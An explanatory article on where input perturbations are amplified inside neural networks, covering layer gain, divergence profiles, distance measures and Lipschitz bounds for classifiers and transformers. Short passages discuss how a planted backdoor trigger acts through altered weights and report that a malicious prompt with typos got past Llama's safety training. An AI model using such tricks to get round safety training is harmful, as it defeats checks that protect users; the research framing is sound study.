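# Tracing where an input perturbation's effect is amplified inside a network

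## Layers, activations and what it means to amplify a perturbation

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. A small change to the input therefore changes the numbers in later layers. Some layers shrink this difference, and others amplify it, meaning that the difference is larger after the layer than before it. Researchers try to locate this growth to explain why a network fails on a misspelt question or a slightly noisy photograph. Locating it might also help people who run deployed models decide which internal signals to watch.

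### Inside a small image classifier and a small transformer

*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes a classifier simple enough to follow from end to end. It sorts tiny colour photographs into ten categories, such as ships and frogs. The network has six convolutional layers. Each one slides small grids of weights (numbers set by training) across its input, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. After each pair of convolutions, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in every two-by-two square. A final dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, produces ten raw scores called logits, one per category. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

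A layer's activation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers it outputs for a given input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that two of the operations above, ReLU and max-pooling, can never enlarge the difference between two activations. For example, if a number is −2 for one image and −1 for another, ReLU removes the difference by turning both into 0. Any growth in the difference in this classifier must therefore come from the weights.

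Most language models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a version with only two layers, each consisting of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block moves information between tokens by forming, for each token, a weighted sum of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The MLP block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length.

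Unlike the layers of the image classifier, these blocks do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one layer's step as

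h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

where h is the residual stream at one token. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The two-layer model shares this plan with far larger ones; GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Layer normalization can also amplify or shrink a perturbation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines it as subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. If two similar vectors both have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the division makes the difference between them about ten times larger. If the standard deviation is about 10, the difference shrinks to about a tenth. The effect on the stream depends on where normalization is placed. The textbook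 *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows the older arrangement, which normalizes after each block's output joins the stream. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalize before each block instead. Nothing then rescales the stream itself until the end, so its vectors, and the differences between them, can grow with depth.

### Clean runs, perturbed runs and layer gain

A perturbation is a change to an input. The network processes the original input in the clean run and the changed input in the perturbed run. Subtracting one run's activation from the other's at each layer gives a series of difference vectors. The size of each vector can be measured by its Euclidean length, although other distance measures can give different results.

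Layer gain is the size of the difference after a layer divided by its size before that layer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, apply the same ratio to a window of several layers. A value below 1 means that the difference contracted, and a value above 1 means that it expanded. Take a network of three layers and an input change of size 0.01:

| Layer | Difference before | Difference after | Gain | Gain in doublings (log₂) |
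|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.5 | −1 |

The gains multiply to 8 × 2 × 0.5 = 8, which matches the eightfold growth from the first difference to the last. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 doublings, so each layer gets a share of the total growth, and a layer that shrinks the difference gets a negative share. The curve of difference against depth is called the divergence profile. Depth matters so much because the gains multiply. A gain of only 1.1 in each of 96 layers would enlarge a difference more than 9,000 times.

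In a transformer, the neutral gain is exactly 1, which is the gain of a layer that adds the same vector to the stream in the clean and perturbed runs. Any departure from 1 comes from a difference between what the layer adds in the two runs.

The main limit of gain as a measure, as Hu and colleagues explain, is that it describes one observed pair of runs, so a different perturbation can have a different gain in the same layer. The Lipschitz constant, by contrast, is the largest gain that a layer could produce for any input. Gain is also undefined when the difference entering a layer is zero. For example, if the typo is early in a prompt and the measurement is at the last token, that token's embedding is identical in both runs, so calculating the first gain would require dividing by zero. Attention then carries the difference over from the misspelt word, so some of the growth measured at one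 token may come from elsewhere in the text rather than from amplification of the difference already there.

### Kinds of perturbation

Random noise is the simplest kind of perturbation, and networks often tolerate it well. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. An adversarial edit is a change computed to cause an error, usually by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's loss. On the same digits, adversarial edits with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

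The size of an input perturbation is a poor guide to its effect on a network's output. Image corruptions imitate what cameras and file formats do to pictures, and researchers usually apply them at graded severities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, tested one of them, Gaussian noise, on a convolutional network that classified 91.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.7% at the mildest of five severities and to 39.9% at the worst. A weak adversarial attack reduced it to 20.6% and a stronger one to 0.1%.

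For language models, the everyday input perturbation is a surface error, such as a typo. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, used six types. They applied typos and simulated scanning errors at a rate of 5% of characters, and whitespace errors, swapped capitals and speech-like misspellings at 10%. They also replaced between 20% and 50% of words with homophones, such as "their" for "there". Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts more heavily by deleting words, replacing them with function words, shuffling letters inside words or inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement reduced accuracy the most, and irrelevant sentences the least.

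Hu and colleagues studied rewrites, which change the wording of a question and are supposed to preserve its answer. Rewrites may not always do this, which is a problem for the whole approach, because a good model's internal states should differ substantially when a rewrite changes what the question asks. An AI-assisted audit of 100 questions, each rewritten in six forms, kept every example of two forms, 61 examples of a third, and none of the other three. The researchers treat these labels as preliminary, but the result is a reason for caution about any study that assumes its pairs mean the same thing.

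Someone who plants a backdoor in a model chooses a trigger phrase, and the model behaves normally until that phrase appears. Adding the same phrase to an untouched model's prompt would be harmless. The amount that the phrase's effect grows inside the network therefore depends on how the weights were changed.

### Changed inputs and changed weights

Everything so far has held the network fixed and varied the input. An attacker, or an ordinary engineering step, can also change the network. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, separate the two effects for a single layer with weights W and input x. If the weights change by ΔW and the input by Δx, the layer's output before its activation function changes by

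WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The first term is the change in the input multiplied by the original weights. The second is the original input multiplied by the change in the weights, and the third is the product of the two changes. If a single weight changes from 2 to 2.05 and its input changes from 3 to 3.1, the terms are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.005.

Song and colleagues studied quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. The second term alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Rounding every layer of one CIFAR-10 network to three bits cut its accuracy on clean images from 87.27% to 19.84%, and giving extra bits to selected layers brought it back to 83.66%. They drop the third term because it is small for rounding errors, but dropping it would be a mistake for a backdoor. The attacker wants altered weights that barely affect the output on ordinary inputs and a trigger that would barely affect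 the output of the original network, so the damage has to come from the third term, which combines the two changes.

The two cases also differ in where the activations first change. A changed input alters them from the start, while changed weights have no effect before the first altered layer. When Labiosa and colleagues attached small trained modules to the middle of a model and fed it clean text, the activations before those modules were bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. This comparison requires a copy of the original model.

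### Where the idea comes from

The layer-by-layer view goes back to the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples. In it, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer can amplify a perturbation, and multiplied the limits to get one for the whole network. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits them with the first such bound, to its authors' knowledge. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the limits ranged from 2.75 in the first convolutional layer to 11 in the fifth. The product of all eight is about 790,000, leaving normalization aside. This is only an upper limit, and the actual amplification may be smaller. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

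*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the phrase "error amplification effect" to explain why a defence had failed. The defence was a network trained to remove adversarial noise from images before classification. Against one strong set of attacks, it removed more than 60% of the noise, measured in pixels, but accuracy did not improve (13.8% with the denoiser, 14.4% without). To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how much each layer's activations differed from those for the clean image, relative to the size of the clean activations, using 30 attacked images. The difference left after denoising grew steadily through the network. By the top layer it was close to that of the untreated attack, and much larger than the difference caused by random noise.

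They then trained the denoiser on the difference in the classifier's logits instead of the difference in pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues later found the same steady growth under attack in another network, but the effect of Gaussian noise peaked at the third layer, dropped and then rose again. These results come from image classifiers that are now long out of date, and they don't show that perturbations generally grow toward the top layers in today's language models.

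### Three meanings of "where"

The question "where is the perturbation amplified?" can have three different answers, and the small table above separates two of them. The activations differ most after layer 2, where the difference reaches 0.16, but layer 1 enlarges the difference most, with a gain of 8. The difference is largest after layer 2 mainly because layer 1 had already enlarged it.

The third meaning concerns which layer's difference changes the output, which cannot be determined from size alone. Suppose the final activation consists of two numbers and the network's decision depends only on the first. A difference of (0.08, 0) can flip the decision, while a difference of (0, 0.08) has no effect on it, even though it is just as large and may have gone through exactly the same gains. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that two perturbations can have the same difference and the same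 gain while a linear readout assigns them different values. Finding the layer therefore takes an experiment such as activation patching, which copies an activation from the clean run into the perturbed run and checks whether the answer recovers.

Labiosa and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they ask which layer is "responsible" for a failure. They compare where the runs diverge most, where restoring clean activations helps, and where a small trained module can repair the damage. In their experiments, these three measures peaked at different layers. The layer where damage can be repaired isn't necessarily where the perturbation grows, since a good place to fix a fault may be far from its origin.

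The choice among these meanings matters in practice to someone operating a deployed model. Garg and Beck point out that real inputs contain scanning errors, bad transcriptions and copy-and-paste debris, and that a model may fail on them silently. An operator would like to know which layers or components to monitor for such inputs, or for signs of tampering. But measuring layer gain requires two runs, one on the clean input and one on the perturbed input, and the operator normally has only the perturbed one. It is an open question whether operators can use amplification measured on known pairs in the laboratory to decide what to monitor when they have no clean run for comparison.

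## Measuring the gap between clean and perturbed activations at each layer

The most direct way to look for amplification is to draw a divergence profile, which takes a set of input pairs and access to the network's activations. The procedure has six steps:

1. Pair each clean input with a perturbed version, and run the network on both.
2. Match the positions, so that each token or image region in the clean run has a counterpart in the perturbed run.
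3. Store every layer's activations at the matched positions.
4. Compute a distance between the two activations at each layer.
5. Average the distances over many pairs.
6. Repeat the measurement with changes that ought to be harmless, and compare.

Averaging matters because the gap varies widely from pair to pair. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, put typos at up to four positions in each of 100 prompts and measured the angle between the clean and perturbed activations at the misspelt token. The mean angle was between 43 and 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, with standard deviations of 10 to 24 degrees.

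A distance is also hard to interpret without a scale. For the last token of the user's message in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, David and colleagues used the angle between unrelated prompts, 34.6 degrees, as the top of the scale. A typo ten tokens earlier moved the activation at that last token by 4.7 degrees, or 14% of the scale. Changing a final question mark to a full stop moved it by 7.9 degrees (23%), and changing it to a slash moved it by 26.4 degrees (76%). Few readers would understand a question differently because it ended in a full stop, so 7.9 degrees is a fair estimate of the effect of a harmless edit there. The scale applies only to the last token, so it can't be used to judge the larger angles at the misspelt word.

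*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) builds the comparison into the distance itself. It scores each layer by

J = ‖mean(typo) − mean(clean)‖² / (spread(clean) + spread(typo))

where the means and spreads are those of the last token's activations over many questions. A layer scores high when typos shift the activations by a lot compared with the ordinary variation between questions. However, typos that push activations in opposite directions cancel out in the mean, so J can be close to zero at a layer where every single pair differs.

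### When a typo changes the number of tokens

Adding noise to an image leaves every pixel in place, so matching positions is easy, but a typo in text can change the number of tokens. A tokenizer might store "because" as one token and split "becuase" into three, which moves every later word two places along. The tenth activations in the two runs would then come from different words, and the difference between them would be large even if the network handled the typo perfectly. Cutting both texts to the same length makes the two sets of activations equal in size but does not restore the match between tokens, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

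For measurements at the misspelt word, David and colleagues used only typos that kept the number of tokens the same. This makes the comparison valid but excludes typos that break a word apart, which may be more disruptive. They measured one such edit, a missing space, only at the last token, which can be matched across the two runs whatever comes before it. Labiosa and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens and compared the averages. This works for texts of any length but dilutes local effects. If a typo changes the activation at only one token in 100, the average changes by a hundredth as much.

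Another option is to measure the effect of token splitting separately. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares typos with retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens. If retokenization alone caused most of the divergence seen with a typo, the misspelling itself would explain little of it.

For the same pair of runs, a profile taken at a typo can look quite different from one taken at the end of the prompt. David and colleagues found no trend with depth at the misspelt token, although the shallowest layer they checked in Llama was layer 8, so they could have missed growth in earlier layers. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens after the typo.

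### Three distances that can disagree

Let h be the clean activation and h′ the perturbed one. Researchers mostly use three distances:

- Absolute distance, ‖h′ − h‖, is the length of the difference vector. It takes no account of how long the activations themselves are.
- Relative distance, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, divides that length by the length of the clean activation. It can rise either because the difference grew or because the clean activation shrank.
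- Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, depends only on the angle θ between the two activations. If the perturbation doubles every number in the activation, the cosine distance is zero.

Suppose the clean activation has lengths of 10, 20 and 80 after three successive layers, and its absolute distances from the perturbed activation are 1, 1.6 and 4. For the cosine column, assume the difference between the two is at right angles to the clean activation.

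| Layer | Clean length | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| 3 | 80 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.0012 |

The absolute distance quadruples while the relative distance halves. If the difference pointed in the same direction as the clean activation instead, the cosine distance would be zero at all three layers.

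The choice between absolute and relative distance depends on what the next layer does with the activation. Modern transformers normalize the residual stream before each block, so a block's response depends roughly on how large the difference is relative to the stream, and relative distance is the better guide. Absolute distance is better for a convolutional layer without normalization, because the layer works on the raw values.

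Growth of the residual stream can account for almost all of an apparent amplification. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) replaced the last token's activation at layer 26 of the language model Qwen-2.5-3B with a random vector and followed the difference to layer 35. The absolute distance between the clean and perturbed activations rose from 122 to 467, nearly fourfold. But the length of the clean activation rose from 86 to 309, so the relative distance went only from 1.41 to 1.51. Cosine similarity was about zero at both layers, which means the two activations already pointed in unrelated directions at layer 26 and had little room to become more different.

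Cosine distance understates small changes because it grows with roughly the square of the angle. It is 0.015 at 10 degrees and 0.134 at 30 degrees, nearly nine times as much, while the straight-line distance between two activations of equal length only triples over the same range. David and colleagues report angles for this reason. Angles leave out changes in length, but this matters little here because typos hardly altered the length of the activations they measured.

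### Profiles of image classifiers

In a 2019 study, Zhang and colleagues defined "neuron sensitivity" as the average absolute change in a channel between clean and attacked images. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces. To compare layers, they used relative change, dividing the absolute change by the size of the channel's clean output. This ratio rose from layer to layer under attack.

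The ratio can jump after a ReLU. Under a weak attack on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, it was 1.09 at the twelfth convolution, 20.60 after the ReLU that follows, and 1.48 at the next convolution. ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so the jump probably comes from the denominator, which becomes very small when ReLU sets nearly all of a channel's clean output to zero. Measuring after ReLU in one network and after a convolution in another could therefore suggest amplification that isn't there.

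Comparing the same layers in two networks is safer. Zhang and colleagues also tested a network trained on adversarial examples. Between the tenth and thirteenth convolutions, the ratio rose from 0.72 to 1.48 in the ordinary network and from 0.12 to 0.23 in the adversarially trained one. The ratio roughly doubled in both, so the adversarially trained network's advantage arose before the tenth convolution.

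*Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) uses the profile to pick out weak layers. Its method, Layer Sustainability Analysis, computes the relative distance at every layer that has weights and flags any layer whose distance is more than η standard deviations above the network's average. The user tunes η by hand. Because the rule compares layers only with one another, it may flag none in a network that is equally fragile throughout.

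Across four architectures, adversarial images produced larger distances than random noise did, and the flagged layer varied by architecture. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the paper gives the flagged layer as layer 2 in one passage and layer 0 in another.

Khalooei and colleagues then tested whether the flagged layer was a useful one to target by penalizing the distance at one chosen layer during training. Their simplest network separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. With ordinary adversarial training, it classified 81.33% of points correctly under an attack of size 0.3. Penalizing the flagged layer raised this to 84.01%, while penalizing either of two other layers gave 80.74% and 81.51%. The flagged layer was also the best choice with three other kinds of adversarial training. This is evidence that a profile can identify a useful layer, though only on a toy problem.

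Later work uses profiles to compare architectures. *The Shape of Noise*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces the Perturbation Evaluation Framework, which breaks down by layer how a vision model responds to image corruption. The paper reports that architectures differ in where they amplify a corruption and where they suppress it, which an overall error rate does not show. It also uses the profiles to decide where to stabilize a network.

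### How different perturbations travel through GPT-2

*Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (emilyzfliu, May 2026) compared three perturbations in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model: replacing tokens with random ones, replacing characters, and shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text. It measured the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed activations at each position, averaged over 128 tokens.

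With random tokens, similarity stayed high in the early layers and dropped most around layers 6 and 7. When half the tokens were random, similarity was roughly 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 when half were shuffled. With character noise, early-layer similarity was at most about 0.7 even at low noise rates, where the other two perturbations gave about 0.95. emilyzfliu's explanation is that character edits change how the text splits into tokens, so the damage occurs before the first layer, while the other perturbations take effect as later layers combine information from across the text.

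Part of this contrast comes from the method. If 5% of tokens are random, the other 95% of positions start out identical in the two runs, which almost guarantees an early similarity near 0.95. The later drop then shows attention spreading the effect to other tokens. The effect need not grow at the changed tokens, so the drop is compatible with the flat profile that David and colleagues found at the misspelt token itself. For character noise, some of the early gap must come from comparing mismatched positions, as emilyzfliu cautions. "5% noise" is also a much heavier perturbation for characters than for tokens, because changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words.

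Chan and colleagues extended this work to six perturbations, four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They found that perturbations can be hard to rank even by their effect on the output. With 30% of characters mistyped, the text GPT-2 generated differed more from the clean version than with 30% random tokens (0.80 against 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the model's prediction error was lower (7.19 against 8.57). Labiosa and colleagues separate divergence profiles that spike early and subside from those that build up late, based on the trend across layers and how much of the initial gap has closed by the last layer.

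### Adding noise in the middle of the network

Researchers can add noise to an activation partway through the network instead of changing the input, then let the remaining layers process the noisy activation. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) describes a method that keeps the input and weights fixed and normally adds Gaussian noise after every activation function, but can also add it at a single layer.

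Injecting noise at a layer shows how the later layers would respond to a disturbance there, whether or not any input could produce it. An input perturbation can change the activation only in ways that the earlier layers allow. Suppose that a layer always outputs two equal numbers. Changing the input could move them from (3, 3) to (4, 4), but only injected noise could produce (3, 4). Ren and colleagues express the restriction on input changes with the Jacobian J of the earlier layers, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. A small input change ε can alter the activation only by about Jε.

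Adding noise to the activations and adding noise to the input gave different results when Ren and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with growing shares of random labels. For each image, they increased the noise until the network made its original prediction in no more than half of the repeated runs. The more random labels a network had learned, the less activation noise this took. The amount of input noise needed had no consistent relationship with the share of random labels. Ren and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU networks, the prediction stops depending on the input once the injected noise is strong enough, so the result of a test at that strength depends on the network and not on the particular image.

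Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, compared depths in DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer, by injecting noise at one layer at a time. The model treats patches of an image as tokens and takes its answer from an extra "class token" that gathers information from the patches. They added noise equal to 10% of each patch token's length, then divided the relative change in the final class token by 0.1, so a score of 1 means that the class token also changed by 10%.

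| Images | Noise added in layers 1–4 | Noise added in layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Cha and colleagues conclude that amplification is concentrated in the early layers for both clean and corrupted images, and that corruption makes it stronger there. The averages are all below 1, so "amplification" here means sensitivity rather than growth. The averages also don't measure the gain of each layer. Noise added at layer 2 passes through ten more layers, while noise added at layer 10 passes through only two, so the early scores include the effect of most of the network. Layer 12 scores exactly zero because no attention remains to carry a change from the patches to the class token. Without it, the late average for clean images would be 0.33. The table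 shows that early disturbances affect the output most, which could be true even if no early layer had an unusually high gain.

The result still has a practical use. Some methods speed up vision transformers by merging similar patch tokens, which disturbs the activations. Cha and colleagues moved most of the merging to later layers without increasing computation, and accuracy on heavily corrupted images rose from 37.99% to 39.16%. Accuracy was 39.40% with no merging. Moving most of the merging to early layers lowered accuracy by 0.87 percentage points.

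Ren and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In ten convolutional classifiers, they found that noise in deeper layers scattered the predictions over more classes than noise in shallow layers did, which they interpret as greater sensitivity in deeper layers. But scatter is a poor measure of damage, because noise in a shallow layer could push nearly every run to the same wrong class and produce very little scatter. The two studies also used different architectures and scaled their noise differently, so they do not directly contradict each other.

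### Movement without damage

A divergence profile can show how much activations moved at each layer, but not whether the movement mattered. The typos that David and colleagues studied turned the activation at the misspelt word by about 50 degrees, yet using a language model as a judge, they found that 94.6% of the pairs of clean and edited prompts had the same intent. Some edits did matter, since one malicious prompt with typos in every second word got past Llama's safety training.

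Later layers can also reverse a change, so a large distance in the middle of a network need not reach the output. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, discuss an earlier measure of robustness that counts a layer as perfectly robust if it never gives two different inputs the same output. The reasoning is that later layers can undo any bad representation if no information has been lost. Wang and Cullina consider this measure too lenient to be very informative about individual layers.

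The GPT-2 analysis directly tested whether the components that react most to a perturbation are the ones that harm the output. emilyzfliu picked out the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) whose attention became most spread out or most concentrated under each perturbation, and switched them off one at a time. Under character noise, switching off either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the clean one. Under shuffling, switching off either of two heads moved the output further from the clean one, so those heads had been limiting the damage. With random tokens, switching off any of the selected heads made little difference. The test covered only a few heads in one small model, but all of them had reacted strongly, and the size of the reaction did not indicate which were harmful.

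## Lipschitz bounds on how much each layer can amplify

A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on how much a layer or a whole network can amplify any perturbation. Researchers can often calculate it from the weights without running any inputs. A divergence profile covers only the input pairs that someone has run through the network, so an untested perturbation could grow far more than the profile shows.

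### Global and local constants

The global Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If f is a layer, K is the ceiling on its gain. Some functions have no such constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the exponential function as an example: its curve gets steeper without limit, so no K is large enough.

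A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) defines it as the largest gain for vanishingly small changes to that input, which is the largest stretch the Jacobian at that point can produce. The exponential function has a local constant of 1 at x = 0 and about 148 at x = 5. A constant can also cover a chosen set, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

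The exact Lipschitz constants of the simple functions inside a network are known. ReLU has a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for softmax, and notes that earlier papers had put both at 1. The layers' constants multiply, so using 1 instead of 1/4 in a network with ten sigmoid layers makes the overall bound about a million times too large.

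### Why a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is its weight matrix and b is a fixed vector. The outputs for a clean input x and a perturbed input x′ differ by W(x′ − x), because b cancels. The gain therefore depends only on W and the direction of x′ − x.

Any matrix rotates its input, stretches it along perpendicular axes, and rotates it again. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. Rotations do not change lengths, so only the stretch affects the gain. Suppose the singular values are 3 and 0.1, and a difference of length 1 has components a and b along the two axes. Its length after the layer is √(9a² + 0.01b²), which reaches its maximum of 3 when the difference lies entirely along the first axis. A difference at 45 degrees to both axes has a gain of about 2.1, and one along the second axis shrinks to a tenth of its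 length.

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of a matrix W with little compute, even when W is big. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by W's transpose, rescales it, and repeats. The vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most. Convolutions are also linear, so the same method works for them.

### Multiplying the constants

Suppose layer f has constant K₁ and the next layer, g, has constant K₂. Applying the definition twice gives

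‖g(f(x′)) − g(f(x))‖ ≤ K₂ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K₂K₁ ‖x′ − x‖

so the two layers together have a constant of at most K₁K₂. Repeating the step for every layer gives the product bound for the whole network, which is how Szegedy and colleagues obtained their limit for AlexNet.

A residual block outputs x + f(x), so its difference has two parts: the one that was already in the stream and the one that the block adds. The combined length is at most the sum of the two lengths:

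‖x′ + f(x′) − x − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ (1 + K) ‖x′ − x‖

Each block therefore contributes a factor of 1 + K. A 12-layer transformer has 24 blocks, and if each had K = 1, the bound would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The true gain can be far lower, because what a block adds may cancel the existing difference. In the extreme case, f(x) = −x has K = 1, so the bound allows a gain of 2, but the block always outputs zero and its gain is 0.

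When K is below 1, the same reasoning also gives a lower bound on the gain. A block with K = 0.2 can cancel at most a fifth of the difference, so its gain is between 0.8 and 1.2.

### Two layers that stretch different directions

Suppose a network has two linear layers. The first has the weight matrix diag(3, 0.1), which multiplies the first number in its input by 3 and the second by 0.1. The second layer has the matrix diag(0.1, 3), which multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 3. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the product bound is 9. But together the layers multiply both numbers by 0.3, so every perturbation shrinks to 30% of its original size.

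| Input change | Gain in layer 1 | Gain in layer 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The bound is 30 times too high because it assumes that both layers can stretch the same perturbation by their maximum factors, but layer 2 shrinks the direction that layer 1 stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* tightens the product by accounting for how closely the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up, including the effect of the activation function between them.

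A layer's Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to where a given perturbation grows, because it measures the stretch in the layer's most-stretched direction, and the perturbation may have almost no component in that direction. In the example, the two layers have the same constant, but the first input change grows only in layer 1 and the second only in layer 2. If layer 1 were diag(5, 0.1), it would have the larger constant, but the change (0, 0.01) would still shrink there and grow in layer 2.

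### How loose the bounds are in practice

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Kim and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers instead estimate it with upper and lower bounds. As *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the product of the layer constants is an upper bound, and the largest gain found on real data is a lower bound. For one network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 997.54, a tighter upper bound of 406.72 and a largest measured value of 27.93, so the true constant could be anywhere between the last two.

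Part of the looseness comes from the activation functions. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bound doesn't use the fact that ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

For transformers, Lipschitz bounds can be too large to be useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter language model trained with a cap on the norm of every weight matrix, which let the researchers set an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in advance. A strict cap gave a smaller bound but could hurt performance. Loosening the cap until the model matched an ordinary baseline raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

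### What a bound can guarantee or rule out

A Lipschitz bound is most useful when someone needs a guarantee about untested inputs. Suppose a classifier's logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most K, and the top logit for some image exceeds the second-highest by m. An input change of size δ moves the logit vector by at most Kδ, so the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2·Kδ. Therefore, no input change smaller than m / (√2·K) can change the predicted class.

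With a margin of 5, a Lipschitz bound of 997.54 guarantees that input changes up to 0.0035 won't alter the decision, and a bound of 406.72 raises this limit to 0.0087. Using 27.93 instead would give 0.13, but without a guarantee, because 27.93 is only the largest gain found so far.

Bounds can also be used to screen layers without clean-perturbed pairs. A layer with a constant of 1 or less cannot amplify any perturbation, and a residual block with K = 0.05 can enlarge a difference by at most 5%. A high constant is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that some perturbation could grow in that layer. Checking whether a particular perturbation did grow requires measuring its gain, so a detector built on layer-by-layer Lipschitz ratios has to compute them from actual activations.

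### Attention has no global constant

Standard dot-product attention compares tokens by taking dot products of their vectors, then uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Dot-product attention can amplify a small change by an arbitrarily large factor, even when each token is a single number. Suppose three tokens have values 0, s and −s, and all the weights in the attention block are 1. The first token's product with every token is zero, so it attends to all three equally and outputs their average, which is also zero. Increasing the first token by a tiny amount ε changes its scores for the other two to εs and −εs, which moves attention toward s and away from −s. The output rises by about (2s² + 1)/3 times ε. The gain is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667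 when s = 100. It grows with the distance between the other two tokens, which has no limit.

In a real transformer something does: normalization before each attention block limits the length of every token's vector. Castin and colleagues derived a bound for this case. If no token's vector is longer than R and the text has n tokens, the constant of a single attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

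Here A combines the matrices that produce the attention scores, V is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging, and the double bars stand for the largest singular value. The bound grows with the square root of the text's length. With ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R all equal to 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 77 for 400.

The square root comes from the case where all n tokens attend only to one token. Changing that token by a length of 1 then changes each of the n outputs by 1, so the combined difference has a length of √n. Castin and colleagues also proved that the worst case grows at this rate for any text of realistic length.

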